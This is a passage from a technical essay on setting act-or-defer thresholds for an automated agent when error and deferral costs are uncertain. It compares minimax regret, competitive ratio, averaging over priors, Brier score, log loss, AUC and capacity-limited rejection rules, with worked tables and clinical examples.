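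The same definitions work when R is unknown. With only two options, as for a single task, E-admissibility and maximality agree, and both return "act or defer" for exactly the contested tasks. Interval dominance can leave more tasks undecided. Suppose a deferral costs between €5 and €10 and an error always costs 100 times as much. R is then 100 and the break-even error rate is 1%, but interval dominance leaves tasks with error rates between 0.5% and 2% undecided because it doesn't account for the two costs rising together.

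With three or more options, the rules can give different results for settings that the ROC convex hull excludes. The middle setting in the earlier ROC example never has the lowest cost, so it is not E-admissible. But it is maximal, because neither the cautious nor the liberal setting beats it across all possible costs. If nothing is known about the costs, both minimax cost and minimax regret rank it above the other two. Its normalised cost is at most 35%, compared with up to 50% for the others.

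Troffaes gives a similar example with bets on a coin. A bet that always pays 2.35 has the best worst case, although for any chance of heads, some other bet has a higher expected gain. Choosing randomly between two of the other bets, with probabilities of 20% and 80%, guarantees an expected gain of 2.40. In the ROC example, an even mixture of the cautious and liberal settings has a cost of 30% everywhere. A company that will never learn the costs and refuses to randomise should therefore not discard every setting below the hull.

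Credal classifiers apply the idea of maximality to class labels. They use a set of priors instead of a single prior, and return several classes when the most probable class depends on the prior. In *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients*, Corani and Antonucci (2012) tested two such classifiers on 40 data sets. One of them returned a single class for 94% of cases on average. The ordinary version of the same classifier was right on 83% of those cases, but on only 52% of the cases where the credal version returned several classes.

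More data usually makes the prior less important, so a credal classifier trained on a very large data set nearly always returns one class. Corani and Antonucci point out that a cost-based reject rule may still reject many of the same cases if the cost of rejection is low. More data about the tasks also doesn't narrow the range of R, so it cannot remove contested cases as it does for a credal classifier.

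A deployed agent can't usefully return "act or defer", because asking a person to choose is already a deferral. If the agent defers on every contested task, it acts only when the error probability is below 1/H. This is the same as the minimax cost rule when costs are measured in units of one deferral. The list of contested tasks is more useful to the manager before deployment.

### Three averages of the same range

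For a single contested task, minimax regret gives the same decision as setting R to the midpoint of its range, provided that costs are measured in units of one deferral's cost. *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity* (D'Adamo, 2021) finds the same midpoint rule for choosing who receives a treatment whose effect is known only within bounds. If there are no other restrictions on the policy, the rule is to treat a person when the midpoint of the bounds is positive. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) gives the same rule for policies that cannot randomise.

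Counting in errors gives a different threshold. Acting then costs e on average and deferring costs 1/R, which lies between 1/H and 1/L. The largest regret is e − 1/H from acting and 1/L − e from deferring. Acting has the smaller maximum when

e < (1/L + 1/H) / 2.

The agent now averages the two break-even error rates, which is the same as using the harmonic mean of L and H for R.

A third criterion, the competitive ratio, divides by the best attainable cost instead of subtracting it. In the worst case, acting costs eH times as much as the better choice, and deferring costs 1/(eL) times as much. Acting has the smaller maximum when eH < 1/(eL), or

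e < 1/√(LH).

This uses the geometric mean of L and H. Each column below gives the value of R that the agent should assume:

| Range of R | Regret in deferrals (arithmetic mean) | Competitive ratio (geometric mean) | Regret in errors (harmonic mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 12 | 11.0 | 10.95 | 10.9 |
| 10 to 100 | 55 | 31.6 | 18.2 |
| 10 to 1,000 | 505 | 100 | 19.8 |
| 1 to 10,000 | 5,000.5 | 100 | 2.0 |

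If an error costs between 10 and 12 times as much as a deferral, the choice of criterion hardly matters. If the range is 10 to 1,000, the highest acceptable error probability is about 0.2% using the arithmetic mean of the two ends, 1% using the geometric mean, and 5% using the harmonic mean. The arithmetic mean is always at least half the upper end, and the harmonic mean is always less than twice the lower end. Over a wide range, the arithmetic mean therefore depends almost entirely on the upper end and the harmonic mean on the lower end.

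The same split between differences and ratios occurs in other threshold problems. *A Comparison of Performance Measures via Online Search* (Boyar, Larsen and Maiti, 2011) studies a seller who sees prices one at a time, all between m and M, and accepts the first that reaches a chosen level p. A seller who turns down an offer just below p may end up with m, so the best price was about p/m times the one received. A seller who accepts p may miss a later offer of M, which makes the ratio M/p. The larger of these ratios is smallest when they are equal, at p = √(mM). Using differences instead of ratios gives p = (m + M)/2. For prices between 10 and 1,000, the two levels are 100 and 505.

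In the 10,000-task example, with R between 10 and 1,000, the three criteria choose three different settings:

| Agent acts on | Share of tasks | Largest regret in deferrals | Largest cost ratio | Largest regret in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0% | 8,920 | 9.3 | 892 |
| A | 60% | **2,950** | 3.7 | 295 |
| A, B | 80% | 8,000 | **2.1** | 105 |
| A, B, C | 95% | 51,500 | 8.4 | **51.5** |
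| everything | 100% | 151,000 | 22.6 | 151 |

The difference arises because the criteria weight the two ends of the range differently. Converting a regret from deferrals to errors means dividing it by R, so a regret at R = 1,000 shrinks 100 times as much as one at R = 10. The competitive ratio minus 1 is the regret divided by the lowest attainable cost, which is 1,080 at R = 10 and 7,000 at R = 1,000, so the regret at R = 1,000 shrinks only about 6.5 times as much. *Competitive Channel-Capacity* (2023) proves a general link of this kind for communication channels in an unknown state. With suitable weights on the states, a solution to the competitive-ratio problem also solves the regret problem, and vice versa.

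### One unknown shared by every task

Applying the single-task thresholds to each group gives the same three settings as the table when the range is 10 to 1,000, but not when it is 10 to 400. The midpoint of the narrower range is 205 deferrals, which gives a threshold of 0.488%, so the formula defers group B, whose error probability is 0.5%. The calculation for the whole batch has the agent act on B, as the previous section found, because acting on B and deferring C can't both be mistakes at the same value of R.

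D'Adamo avoids this problem by assuming that the uncertainty is "rectangular", meaning that the unknown effect for each kind of person can take any value within its bounds regardless of the others, so each case can be judged alone. This assumption fails when all tasks share a single R. *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) notes a related difficulty with sequences of treatments, where evaluating one plan by minimax regret depends on the value of every other plan. It chooses the plan with the best worst case instead of minimizing regret.

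Anderson and Zachary show the effect with two identical projects. Each project costs 3 more than doing nothing in one scenario and 4 less in the other. Each should go ahead when judged separately, because building it risks a regret of 3 and not building it risks 4. But only one should go ahead when they are judged together, because building both risks a regret of 6, building neither risks 8, and building one risks 4.

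With many tasks the shift can be large. Suppose the error probabilities of the contested tasks are spread evenly between 1/H and 1/L, and the agent acts on those below t. Adding up the regrets, counted in deferrals, gives a total proportional to

(1 − tL)²/L at the lowest R and (tH − 1)²/H at the highest.

The larger of the two regrets is smallest when they are equal, at t = 1/√(LH). This batch threshold is the same geometric mean that the competitive ratio gives for one task. For 1,000 such tasks and a range from 10 to 1,000, a threshold of 1% has a largest regret of about 409 deferrals, compared with about 485 for the single-task threshold of 0.2%. Most of these tasks have error probabilities well above 1%, and deferring them creates a large possible regret at R = 10. The 1% threshold reduces the total regret at that cost by acting on more of the safer tasks.

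Whether to use the batch calculation depends on whether the tasks share the same unknown. The value of an hour of a reviewer's time affects every task, but who needs a folder on a shared drive is mostly a separate question for each folder. In the second case, judging each folder alone guards against the possibility that every deletion was harmful and every deferral was needless, which is hard to believe for thousands of unrelated folders.

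### Which cost should be the unit?

If one of the two costs is known in money, regret should be measured in units of that cost. Suppose a deferral always costs €5 and a wrong action costs between €50 and €5,000. Regret in euros is then five times regret in deferrals, so the agent should act on group A alone. If instead a wrong action always costs €500 and a deferral costs between €0.50 and €50, R again lies between 10 and 1,000, but regret in euros is 500 times regret in errors, so the agent should act on A, B and C.

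It is reasonable for the answers to differ, because R = 1,000 means that errors are very expensive in the first company but that deferrals cost almost nothing in the second. A needless error still costs the second company only €500. Counting in the wrong unit would make it defer groups B and C to avoid a loss that it doesn't face, and would raise its largest regret from €25,750 to €147,500.

Wang and Tang raise a similar objection to a method by Liu and Zhou, which fixes one error cost at 1 and lets the other vary within an interval. Fitting real cost tables to this format rescales each one by a different factor, so their total costs can no longer be meaningfully compared. Minimax cost also depends on the unit. The worst case is R = 1,000 when costs are counted in deferrals, but R = 10 when they are counted in errors, because each deferral then costs 1/R.

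The argument needs extending when both costs are uncertain. Let a deferral cost between €2 and €20 and a wrong action between €200 and €2,000, independently of each other. R once more lies between 10 and 1,000. For one task, the largest regret in euros is 2,000e − 2 from acting and 20 − 200e from deferring, so the agent should act when

e < (2 + 20) / (200 + 2,000) = 1%.

In general, the break-even error rate is the midpoint of the deferral costs divided by the midpoint of the error costs. This equals the arithmetic or harmonic mean when one of the costs is fixed, and the geometric mean here because both costs vary by a factor of ten. Across all 10,000 tasks, using regret in euros selects groups A and B, with a maximum regret of €21,000. A company that knows only the range of R therefore lacks information that affects the decision.

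The argument fails when the exchange rate between two kinds of harm is unknown. A hospital may know that a deferral takes one specialist hour and that an error means one missed illness, while its staff disagree about whether a missed illness is worth 10 hours or 1,000. Neither hours nor missed illnesses is the natural unit, and choosing either favours one side of the disagreement.

The competitive ratio is the same in any unit, which makes it attractive here. *A Minimax-MDP Framework with Future-imposed Conditions for Learning-augmented Problems* (2025) suggests that the ratio's normalisation may make comparisons with hindsight more meaningful than regret does, especially when demand varies widely. But the ratio depends on costs that the decision can't change. If the company in the 10,000-task example also pays a fixed fee worth 3,000 deferrals under every setting, the largest ratio becomes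 1.72 for A and 1.80 for A and B. The choice moves from 80% of tasks to 60%, although the fee doesn't depend on which tasks the agent handles. Such a fee doesn't affect regret.

A hospital in this position can calculate the threshold in both units. For one task and a cost range from 10 to 1,000, acting is better below 0.2% and deferring is better above 5% under both calculations. Between those rates the calculations disagree, so someone has to make a value judgement.

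### When the highest cost has no limit

People often find it easier to name the lowest plausible cost of an error than the highest. In the next table, L stays at 10 while H rises. The last four columns give the share of the 10,000 tasks that the agent handles, and the first two of those columns count costs in deferrals.

| Highest R | Contested | Minimax cost | Minimax regret | Competitive ratio | Regret in errors |
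|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 100 | 15% | 80% | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 0% | 60% | 60% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 95% | 0% | 0% | 60% | 95% |
| 100,000 | 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 95% |

When costs are measured in deferrals, minimax cost allows action on a single task only if e < 1/H, and minimax regret only if e < 2/(L + H). Both thresholds fall to zero as H grows, and the second is never more than twice the first. For a batch, the regret of any setting that allows errors grows without limit as H increases, while the regret of deferring everything is at most one deferral per task. Both methods therefore eventually defer every task that has any chance of error.

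Randomising doesn't prevent this. For one contested task, the probability of acting that minimises the largest regret is

(1 − eL) / (e(H − L)),

which also falls to zero as H grows. For a task from group A, with L = 10 and H = 1,000,000, it is about 0.2%.

Extreme caution also appears with real data and finite bounds. D'Adamo applied several criteria to data from a US study of subsidised job training. Under two criteria that maximise the worst case, nobody would be trained. He notes the common criticism that such rules are too conservative and very sensitive to the range of possibilities. He also quotes a textbook by Berger that calls using the minimax principle in actual decisions "definitely suspect".

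The last column of the table stays at 95% because, when the cost of an error is known, an unlimited R means that deferring might cost nothing. A wrong action still can't cause more regret than the cost of an error, so the extreme result arises only when that cost has no limit.

Removing the limits on R at both ends can also leave a criterion unable to rank the settings. If R can be arbitrarily close to zero and arbitrarily large, every setting in the example has an unlimited competitive ratio. *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples* (2026) finds a comparable tie in a problem where the aim is to improve a quantile of the outcomes, such as the median. In the cases it covers, if the possible outcomes include every combination of independent yes-or-no results, all treatment rules have a maximum regret of 1, so all of them count as optimal.

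A finite H avoids these results, but the choice of H then strongly affects the threshold. Over a wide range, doubling H roughly halves the error probability at which minimax regret lets the agent act. In the example, raising H from 1,000 to 10,000 stops the agent from acting at all. Anderson and Zachary warn that minimax methods often replace an arbitrary choice of probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. Here a value just below H counts fully and one just above it is ignored, whereas a prior over costs could reduce the weight gradually.

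H should be an upper bound on the average cost of a wrong action, because R in the expected cost eR is an average. Suppose a wrong deletion usually costs as much as 10 deferrals, but one in 10,000 destroys something worth a million deferrals. The average is then about 110. If as many as one in 100 could be that bad, the average could be about 10,000. Setting H at a million would treat every wrong deletion as a disaster, while setting it at 110 requires good evidence that disasters are rare. A bound on R therefore includes an estimate of a probability, even though minimax methods are meant to work without one.

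A company can also enforce a bound by limiting what the agent can do. If the agent can only move folders to a bin that keeps them for 30 days, most wrong deletions cost no more than restoring a folder. If it can't pay more than €5,000 at a time and a deferral costs €5, the money lost through one wrong payment is at most the cost of 1,000 deferrals. The company still has to estimate any further damage, such as a supplier stopping deliveries after a missed payment.

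## Can averaging over plausible costs replace the worst case?

A manager who finds some values of R more likely than others can put a prior (a probability distribution) over them and choose the setting with the lowest expected cost, instead of planning for the worst case. Only the mean costs matter if the manager must fix the threshold before learning R, but the whole distribution matters if the threshold can wait until R is known.

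### A threshold fixed before the costs are known

A setting's expected numbers of errors and deferrals don't change with the costs, so its expected total cost depends only on the mean cost of an error and the mean cost of a deferral. The best setting is the one that would have the lowest expected total cost if R equalled the effective ratio, which is the mean cost of an error divided by the mean cost of a deferral.

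Averaging over plausible costs removes several complications of minimax regret. The manager never needs to randomise, and adding a reckless setting to the list can't change the choice between the others. The manager can also judge each task by itself, because the expected total cost is the sum of the tasks' expected costs, even when all tasks share one unknown R.

However, a prior on R alone is not enough. Suppose R lies between 10 and 1,000 with a log-uniform prior, which gives every doubling of R within the range the same probability. If a deferral always costs 1, the mean cost of an error is

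(1,000 − 10) / ln 100 ≈ 215.

This is just above the switching point of 200, so in the 10,000-task example the agent should act on group A alone. If an error always costs 1, the mean cost of a deferral is

(1/10 − 1/1,000) / ln 100 ≈ 0.0215.

The effective ratio is then 1/0.0215, or about 46.5, and the agent should act on groups A and B. The prior on R is the same in both cases.

| Prior for R between 10 and 1,000 | Effective ratio if a deferral costs 1 | Effective ratio if an error costs 1 |
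|---|---|---|
| uniform in R | 505 (A) | 215 (A) |
| log-uniform | 215 (A) | 46.5 (A, B) |
| uniform in 1/R | 46.5 (A, B) | 19.8 (A, B, C) |

Moving from the left column to the right has the same effect as moving down one row. The right column fixes the cost of an error instead of the cost of a deferral, which divides all costs by R and so gives high values of R less weight, as the next prior down also does. The extreme entries, 505 and 19.8, are also the values that minimax regret assumes for a single task in the two units.

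*Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) gives the general form of the expected cost for classifiers with two kinds of error. It describes the two error costs by their sum and by one cost's share of that sum. The expected cost weights each share by its probability density times the average sum of the costs at that share. A prior on the share is therefore enough only if the sum doesn't depend on the share.

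When both costs are uncertain, the manager should average each one separately and then divide. In the earlier example, where a deferral costs between €2 and €20 and a wrong action between €200 and €2,000, independent log-uniform priors give means of about €7.82 and €782, so the effective ratio is 100. Averaging R itself would give about 153, which is too high because the order of averaging and dividing matters.

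### What happens to the upper limit

Averaging makes the threshold depend less on the highest possible R, but how much less depends on the prior. Suppose costs are measured in deferrals and the prior is log-uniform, starting at 10. Raising the upper limit to 10,000 gives a mean R of about 1,450, and the agent still acts on group A, whereas an agent using minimax regret would defer everything. At an upper limit of 100,000, the mean is about 10,900, and the averaging agent also defers everything.

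A prior that falls off faster needs no upper limit. Under a lognormal prior, the logarithm of R follows a bell curve, so R can be arbitrarily large. But if the median is 100 and 95% of the probability lies between 10 and 1,000, the mean is only about 199. Acting on A alone and acting on A and B are then almost equally good. If the chance that R exceeds some value falls only in inverse proportion to that value, however, the mean is infinite, and the agent again has to defer every task that carries any risk of error.

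A choice with a low expected cost can still turn out badly. If the manager lets the agent act on A and B and R turns out to be 1,000, the company's total cost exceeds that of acting on A alone by the cost of 8,000 deferrals. A company that runs many agents with unrelated cost ratios can expect such losses to average out, but a company with one agent and one permanent value of R can't, so it may reasonably consider the largest regret as well as the mean.

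### Costs that become known at deployment

A manager who will learn R before setting the threshold should average something else, namely the lowest attainable cost at each R, which is the lower envelope of the cost curve. The envelope bends, so its average depends on how the probability is spread and not only on the mean. Three priors with the same mean of 215 show how much this matters, with costs in units of one deferral:

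| Prior | Expected cost if the threshold is fixed first | Expected cost if R is known first | Value of knowing R |
|---|---|---|---|
| R is 215 for certain | 4,645 | 4,645 | 0 |
| log-uniform from 10 to 1,000 | 4,645 | 3,592 | 1,053 |
| R is 10 (79%) or 1,000 (21%) | 4,645 | 2,306 | 2,339 |

The last column shows the most that a study of the costs could be worth for this batch of tasks. Under the log-uniform prior, finding out R is worth at most the price of 1,053 deferrals.

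Which agent or classifier to buy also depends on whether the buyer will fix one threshold or adjust it as the costs change. If the buyer will fix it, the better product is the one with the lower cost at the effective ratio. If the buyer will adjust it, a product that does well at many different ratios may be better. Several standard scores for classifiers are averages over cost ratios, with the threshold adjusted to each ratio.

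### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score of a classifier is the mean squared difference between its scores and the outcomes, with 1 for a positive case and 0 for a negative one. It is also an average cost over all possible cost ratios. Suppose a false positive costs 2c and a false negative costs 2(1 − c), so that the two costs add up to 2. A user who treats the scores as probabilities sets the threshold at c. Suppose also that c is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and consider a case with score s.

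- **A negative case** produces a false alarm at every threshold below s. The average cost is the integral of 2c from 0 to s, which is s².
- **A positive case** produces a miss at every threshold above s. The average cost is the integral of 2(1 − c) from s to 1, which is (1 − s)².

These are the squared errors, so their mean over all cases is the Brier score. The result holds even if the scores are badly calibrated, as long as the user sets thresholds as if the scores were probabilities. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) trace the result to 1966 work by Shuford and others in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. They call the averaged cost "regret" and measure it against a classifier that never errs, whereas minimax regret compares a setting with the best available one.

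Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true class, comes from a different weighting. Dividing the same costs by 2c(1 − c) before integrating gives −ln s for a positive case and −ln(1 − s) for a negative one. This weights the log-odds, ln(c/(1 − c)), uniformly, so extreme cost ratios count for much more. The Brier score gives thresholds between 90% and 99.9% about a quarter of the weight it gives those between 50% and 90%, whereas log loss gives the higher range more than twice the weight of the lower one.

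### Averaging only over a plausible interval

Both scores include cost ratios that nobody would consider for a given application. Flores and colleagues therefore derive versions that average only over thresholds from a lower limit l to an upper limit u. First move every score that lies outside the interval to the nearer limit, and call the result s′. Then, with y as the outcome,

average cost = [mean of (y − s′)² − mean of (y − y′)²] / (u − l),

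where y′ is u for positive cases and l for negative ones. The second mean removes the part of the squared error that comes from the limits themselves, so a perfect classifier has a cost of 0. The formula in the paper's main text is off by a factor of 2 that appears in its own proof, and letting the two error costs add up to 2 removes the discrepancy.

Suppose the plausible thresholds run from 5% to 20% and a healthy patient has a score of 60%. The score counts as 20%, so the patient adds (0.04 − 0.0025)/0.15 = 0.25 to the sum of costs. A score of 90% would add the same amount, because both scores give a false alarm at every threshold in the interval. The bounded score therefore doesn't reward accuracy outside the interval, though it never penalises an honest probability.

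The bounded log loss works in the same way. It is the log loss of the moved scores minus the log loss of the moved outcomes, divided by the length of the interval in log-odds. (The printed formula has the sign reversed.)

Flores and colleagues applied both scores to a decision about breast cancer prevention. Doctors often recommend the drug tamoxifen when a woman's estimated cancer risk exceeds a threshold, but they disagree about what it should be. An older standard is 1.66%, some of the literature uses 2%, and the US Preventive Services Task Force recommends 3%. Failing to treat a woman who develops cancer counts as 59 times as bad as treating one who doesn't at a threshold of 1.66%, and 32 times as bad at 3%.

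They compared logistic regression models, with and without breast tissue density as an input, with two versions of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. They had modified one version to use an internal threshold of 2% during training. The logistic model without tissue density scored almost the same as the one with it, so the table leaves it out:

| Model | Area under the ROC curve | Brier score | Log loss | Brier score, 1.66–3% | Log loss, 1.66–3% |
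|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with tissue density | 0.606 | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost | 0.574 | 0.0263 | 0.155 | 0.000662 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost with 2% threshold | 0.591 | 0.0415 | 0.193 | 0.000545 | 0.0123 |

The modified version has by far the worst Brier score and log loss over all thresholds, but within the disputed interval its scores are 18% and 20% better than the others'. Moderate changes to the interval's limits did not alter this ranking. The modified version is the better choice for a clinic that only needs to decide who gets tamoxifen, but not for one that also tells patients their risk, because its probabilities are less accurate overall. This single data set shows that the ranking can reverse, but not how often it does.

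Flores and colleagues regard a uniform prior over the interval as the least structured choice that fits the limits. The prior's exact shape hardly matters for tamoxifen, but it matters a lot for an agent with R between 10 and 1,000. A uniform prior on the break-even error rate puts 91% of the weight on values of R below 100, while a uniform prior on its log-odds puts only about half there.

### Decision curves

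Medical researchers often use decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. It plots a classifier's net benefit against the threshold c, where

net benefit = share of true positives − share of false positives × c/(1 − c).

Both shares are fractions of all patients. At a threshold of 5%, for example, one correctly treated patient makes up for 19 needless treatments. Doctors look at the curve only over the thresholds they find plausible.

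Assel and colleagues used this method in 2017 to argue that the Brier score is unsuitable for judging clinical value, because it averages over thresholds that no clinician would use. Flores and colleagues reproduced their simulation with a million simulated patients. The published figures fit a disease that affects 20% of patients, a sensitive test that detects 95% of the sick but flags half of the healthy, and a specific test that detects half of the sick and flags 5% of the healthy:

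| Policy | Brier score | Net benefit at 5% | Net benefit at 20% | Brier score, 5–20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Specific test | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Treat everybody | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Treat nobody | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

The ordinary Brier score ranks treating nobody above using the sensitive test, although treating nobody has zero net benefit. The bounded score ranks the sensitive test first. Its ranking differs from the ranking by net benefit at a 5% threshold mainly in where it places treating everybody, which does well at 5% but has no net benefit at 20%. The critique by Assel and colleagues is therefore a good argument against averaging over all thresholds, but not against averaging in general.

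At any one threshold, net benefit and expected cost rank classifiers the same way. Their averages over thresholds can still rank them differently, because net benefit fixes the value of a correct treatment while the Brier score fixes the sum of the two error costs. Flores and colleagues defend the second choice with the example of prostate cancer, where patients may agree on the value of survival but disagree about how bad the side effects of treatment are, so the harm of an untreated cancer is the same for everyone and only the cost of treatment varies.

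This is again the problem of choosing a unit, but it is mild over a narrow range. Between thresholds of 5% and 20%, averaging net benefit gives the upper end only about 19% more weight relative to the lower end than the bounded Brier score does. Counting costs in false alarms instead would change the relative weight by a factor of four.

### The dispute over the area under the ROC curve

The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. It can be computed without specifying costs, which partly explains its popularity. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. Accuracy was the most common measure at the two general conferences, and the area under the ROC curve was the most common at the health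 conference. Fewer than 15% of papers used scores such as the Brier score or log loss.

Adams and Hand objected in 1999 to comparing classifiers by the area under the ROC curve, in a passage that Drummond and Holte quote. When the ROC curves of two classifiers cross, one is better for some cost ratios and the other for the rest. An average over all ratios is worthless to people who know which side of the crossing the true ratio is on, even if they don't know its exact value. Adams and Hand observed that experts can often give plausible limits for the ratio, and proposed an index that ranks the classifiers at each ratio within those limits.

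Hand's objection of 2009 goes further. Suppose the user always sets the threshold with the lowest cost. Hand shows that the area then measures an average cost, but with a prior over cost ratios that comes from the classifier's own scores. If the two error costs add up to 1 and π is the share of positives, this average is

2π(1 − π)(1 − area).

A spam filter whose scores cluster near 0 and 1 is thus judged mainly on extreme cost ratios, while one whose scores cluster around 0.5 is judged mainly on nearly equal costs. But losing a legitimate message is equally bad whichever filter loses it. Hand compares judging filters this way to measuring two people with rulers whose units depend on their heights.

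Hand proposed the H measure, which uses the same prior over costs for every classifier. The default prior peaks at equal costs and falls to zero at both extremes. Hand admits that this default is partly arbitrary and recommends using expert knowledge where it exists. The default is a poor fit for high-stakes decisions because it puts less than 3% of its weight on thresholds between 90% and 99.9%.

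Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011) replied in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* that the problem comes from assuming optimal thresholds. Users may not know how to find the best threshold, and the best one on validation data may not be the best on new data. If the user instead picks a case at random and takes its score as the threshold, while the cost ratio is uniformly distributed, the average cost depends on the area in the same way for every classifier. When both classes are equally common and the error costs add up to 2, it is

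1/4 + (1 − area)/2.

Even a perfect ranking has an average cost of 1/4, because a random threshold wastes much of it.

In *Threshold Choice Methods*, Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2011) extend this reply into a general account. A model that produces scores has no expected cost until someone says how its threshold will be chosen. They compare a naive Bayes model with a decision tree under a uniform prior on the cost ratio:

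| How the user sets the threshold | Naive Bayes | Decision tree | Measure that gives the average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 | error rate |
| equal to the threshold that the costs imply | 0.328 | 0.231 | Brier score |
| so that the share labelled positive equals a miss's share of the two error costs | 0.188 | 0.248 | area under the ROC curve |

The naive Bayes model ranks cases better (an area under the curve of 0.79 against 0.67), but its scores are poor estimates of probability, so it has the lower cost only if the user relies on the order of the scores and ignores their values. The first row is for a threshold fixed in advance. Under a uniform prior, the two types of error have the same mean cost, so counting errors is enough.

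The paper also measures how much it helps to know the costs at deployment. If the user picks a threshold between 0 and 1 at random, the average cost is the mean absolute error. If the user instead sets the threshold according to the costs, it is the mean squared error, or Brier score. For a negative case with a score of 0.3, this lowers the average cost from 0.3 to 0.09. If the user could always find the best threshold, the average cost would fall further, to the Brier score minus the error due to poor calibration, but the paper calls this bound unrealistic.

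In their answer, *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate…*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) accept that the area is coherent for screening, where a clinic can examine only a certain share of people and must set the threshold to match. This limit justifies using different thresholds for different classifiers. But using the area assumes that every share is equally likely, from almost nobody to almost everybody, and few clinics are that uncertain about their capacity.

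The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about how people set thresholds. Hand's objection holds for a reject rule that derives its threshold from costs, so the area under the curve is the wrong measure there. If reviewers can take only a limited number of cases, the order of the scores matters more than their values, but an average over all possible capacities is still too broad.

### Scores for a decision to defer

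All these measures describe a choice between two actions, which is enough for an agent that either acts or defers. Flores and colleagues leave the extension to more than two classes for future work. Their cost model goes back to a 1922 paper by Ångström on weather warnings, in which a precaution costs the same whether or not the storm comes, and going without one has a cost only if it does. Deferring is this kind of precaution, with the agent's own error in place of the storm.

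To score an agent, let y be 1 if its action would be wrong and 0 if it would be right, and let s be its stated error probability. The threshold is the break-even error rate, 1/R. With limits of 0.1% and 10%, the bounded formulas give the extra cost of letting the agent follow its own error probabilities, averaged over R from 10 to 1,000, compared with an agent that knows in advance when it would be wrong. The calculation holds the cost of an error fixed and requires test tasks on which the agent's answer can be checked even where it would have deferred.

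For a classifier with three options (positive, negative or defer), the ordinary Brier score works if both errors cost the same. Let each error cost 1, and let the deferral cost d be equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1/2, the highest cost at which deferring can be worthwhile. Take a positive case with a score s below 1/2. Chow's rule defers it when d is below s, at a cost of d, and labels it negative when d is above s, at a cost of 1. The average over d is

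2 × [s²/2 + (1/2 − s)] = (1 − s)².

If s is above 1/2, the rule defers the case when d is below 1 − s and otherwise labels it correctly, so the average cost is again (1 − s)². By symmetry, a negative case has an average cost of s². The Brier score is therefore also the average cost of a classifier that can defer, when we know only that the deferral cost is low enough for deferring to be an option.

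## Can a limit on errors or deferrals stand in for unknown costs?

Averaging over costs requires a prior, and a manager may have no idea which values of R are likely, but often knows how many cases the staff can review in a day or what error rate a contract allows. Pietraszek therefore proposed two models that replace the cost of a deferral with a limit. The models use coverage (the share of cases the classifier acts on) and selective risk (the error rate among those cases).

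In the bounded-abstention model, the user caps the share of deferrals, and a program finds the thresholds that minimize selective risk. In the bounded-improvement model, the user caps selective risk, and the program minimizes deferrals.

Pietraszek illustrates both kinds of limit with a system that sorts alerts about possible computer intrusions. If c alerts arrive each minute and a human analyst can check only m of them, the system can defer at most a share m/c. If a contract instead caps the harm from missed intrusions and false notifications, the system should pass the analyst as few alerts as the cap allows. When the two kinds of error differ in cost, selective risk becomes the average error cost per case acted on. The user then doesn't need to know the cost of a deferral, but must still know how the two error costs compare.

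### The same rule with a different threshold

Franc and colleagues prove that both models lead to the same kind of rule as known costs do, a threshold on each case's expected loss. The reason is clear when an agent defers a task with a 1% error probability and acts on one with 3%. Swapping them lowers the expected number of errors without changing the number of deferrals, so the original choice can't be the best under either limit or under any costs.

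When costs are known, the threshold is the break-even error rate, 1/R, whatever the mix of cases, but a threshold set by a limit on errors or deferrals depends on the mix. Suppose the agent in the 10,000-task example may have a selective risk of at most 0.2%. Acting on all 8,000 tasks in groups A and B gives 13 expected errors, three fewer than the limit allows. Each task from group C adds 0.03 expected errors but raises the number allowed by only 0.002, so the agent can also act on about 107 of the 1,500 tasks in group C, chosen at random.

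The cap is 0.2%, but the riskiest tasks the agent acts on have a 3% chance of error, and acting on them is worthwhile only if R is at most 33.3. A manager who mistook the cap for a break-even error rate would conclude that R was 500. The threshold is never below the cap, because the cap applies to the average task and the threshold applies to the riskiest one.

The gap is also large when risk varies smoothly. *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava, 2024) describes two groups of people whose measurements follow bell curves two standard deviations apart. The best possible classifier mislabels 15.9% of them, and the target is a 5% error rate among the people it labels. If the groups are equally large, the classifier has to defer about 43% of people to reach the target, and the hardest cases it still labels have an error probability of about 14%. The 5% cap therefore corresponds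 to R ≈ 1/0.14 ≈ 7, not 1/0.05 = 20.

Choosing a threshold from a limit on errors or deferrals requires less of the confidence scores than choosing one from costs. Franc and colleagues show that the scores only have to rank cases correctly by risk, even if they are not calibrated. A developer can meet a 20% limit on deferrals without labelled cases by deferring the 20% of cases with the lowest confidence. Meeting a limit on errors does require labelled cases, and the error rate measured on them is uncertain.

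### Limits on the ROC curve

When costs are known, the two thresholds of a two-class classifier can be set independently. A limit on deferrals makes each depend on the other, because deferring more patients near one threshold leaves fewer deferrals for patients near the other. Pietraszek found no general algebraic solution and used a numerical search.

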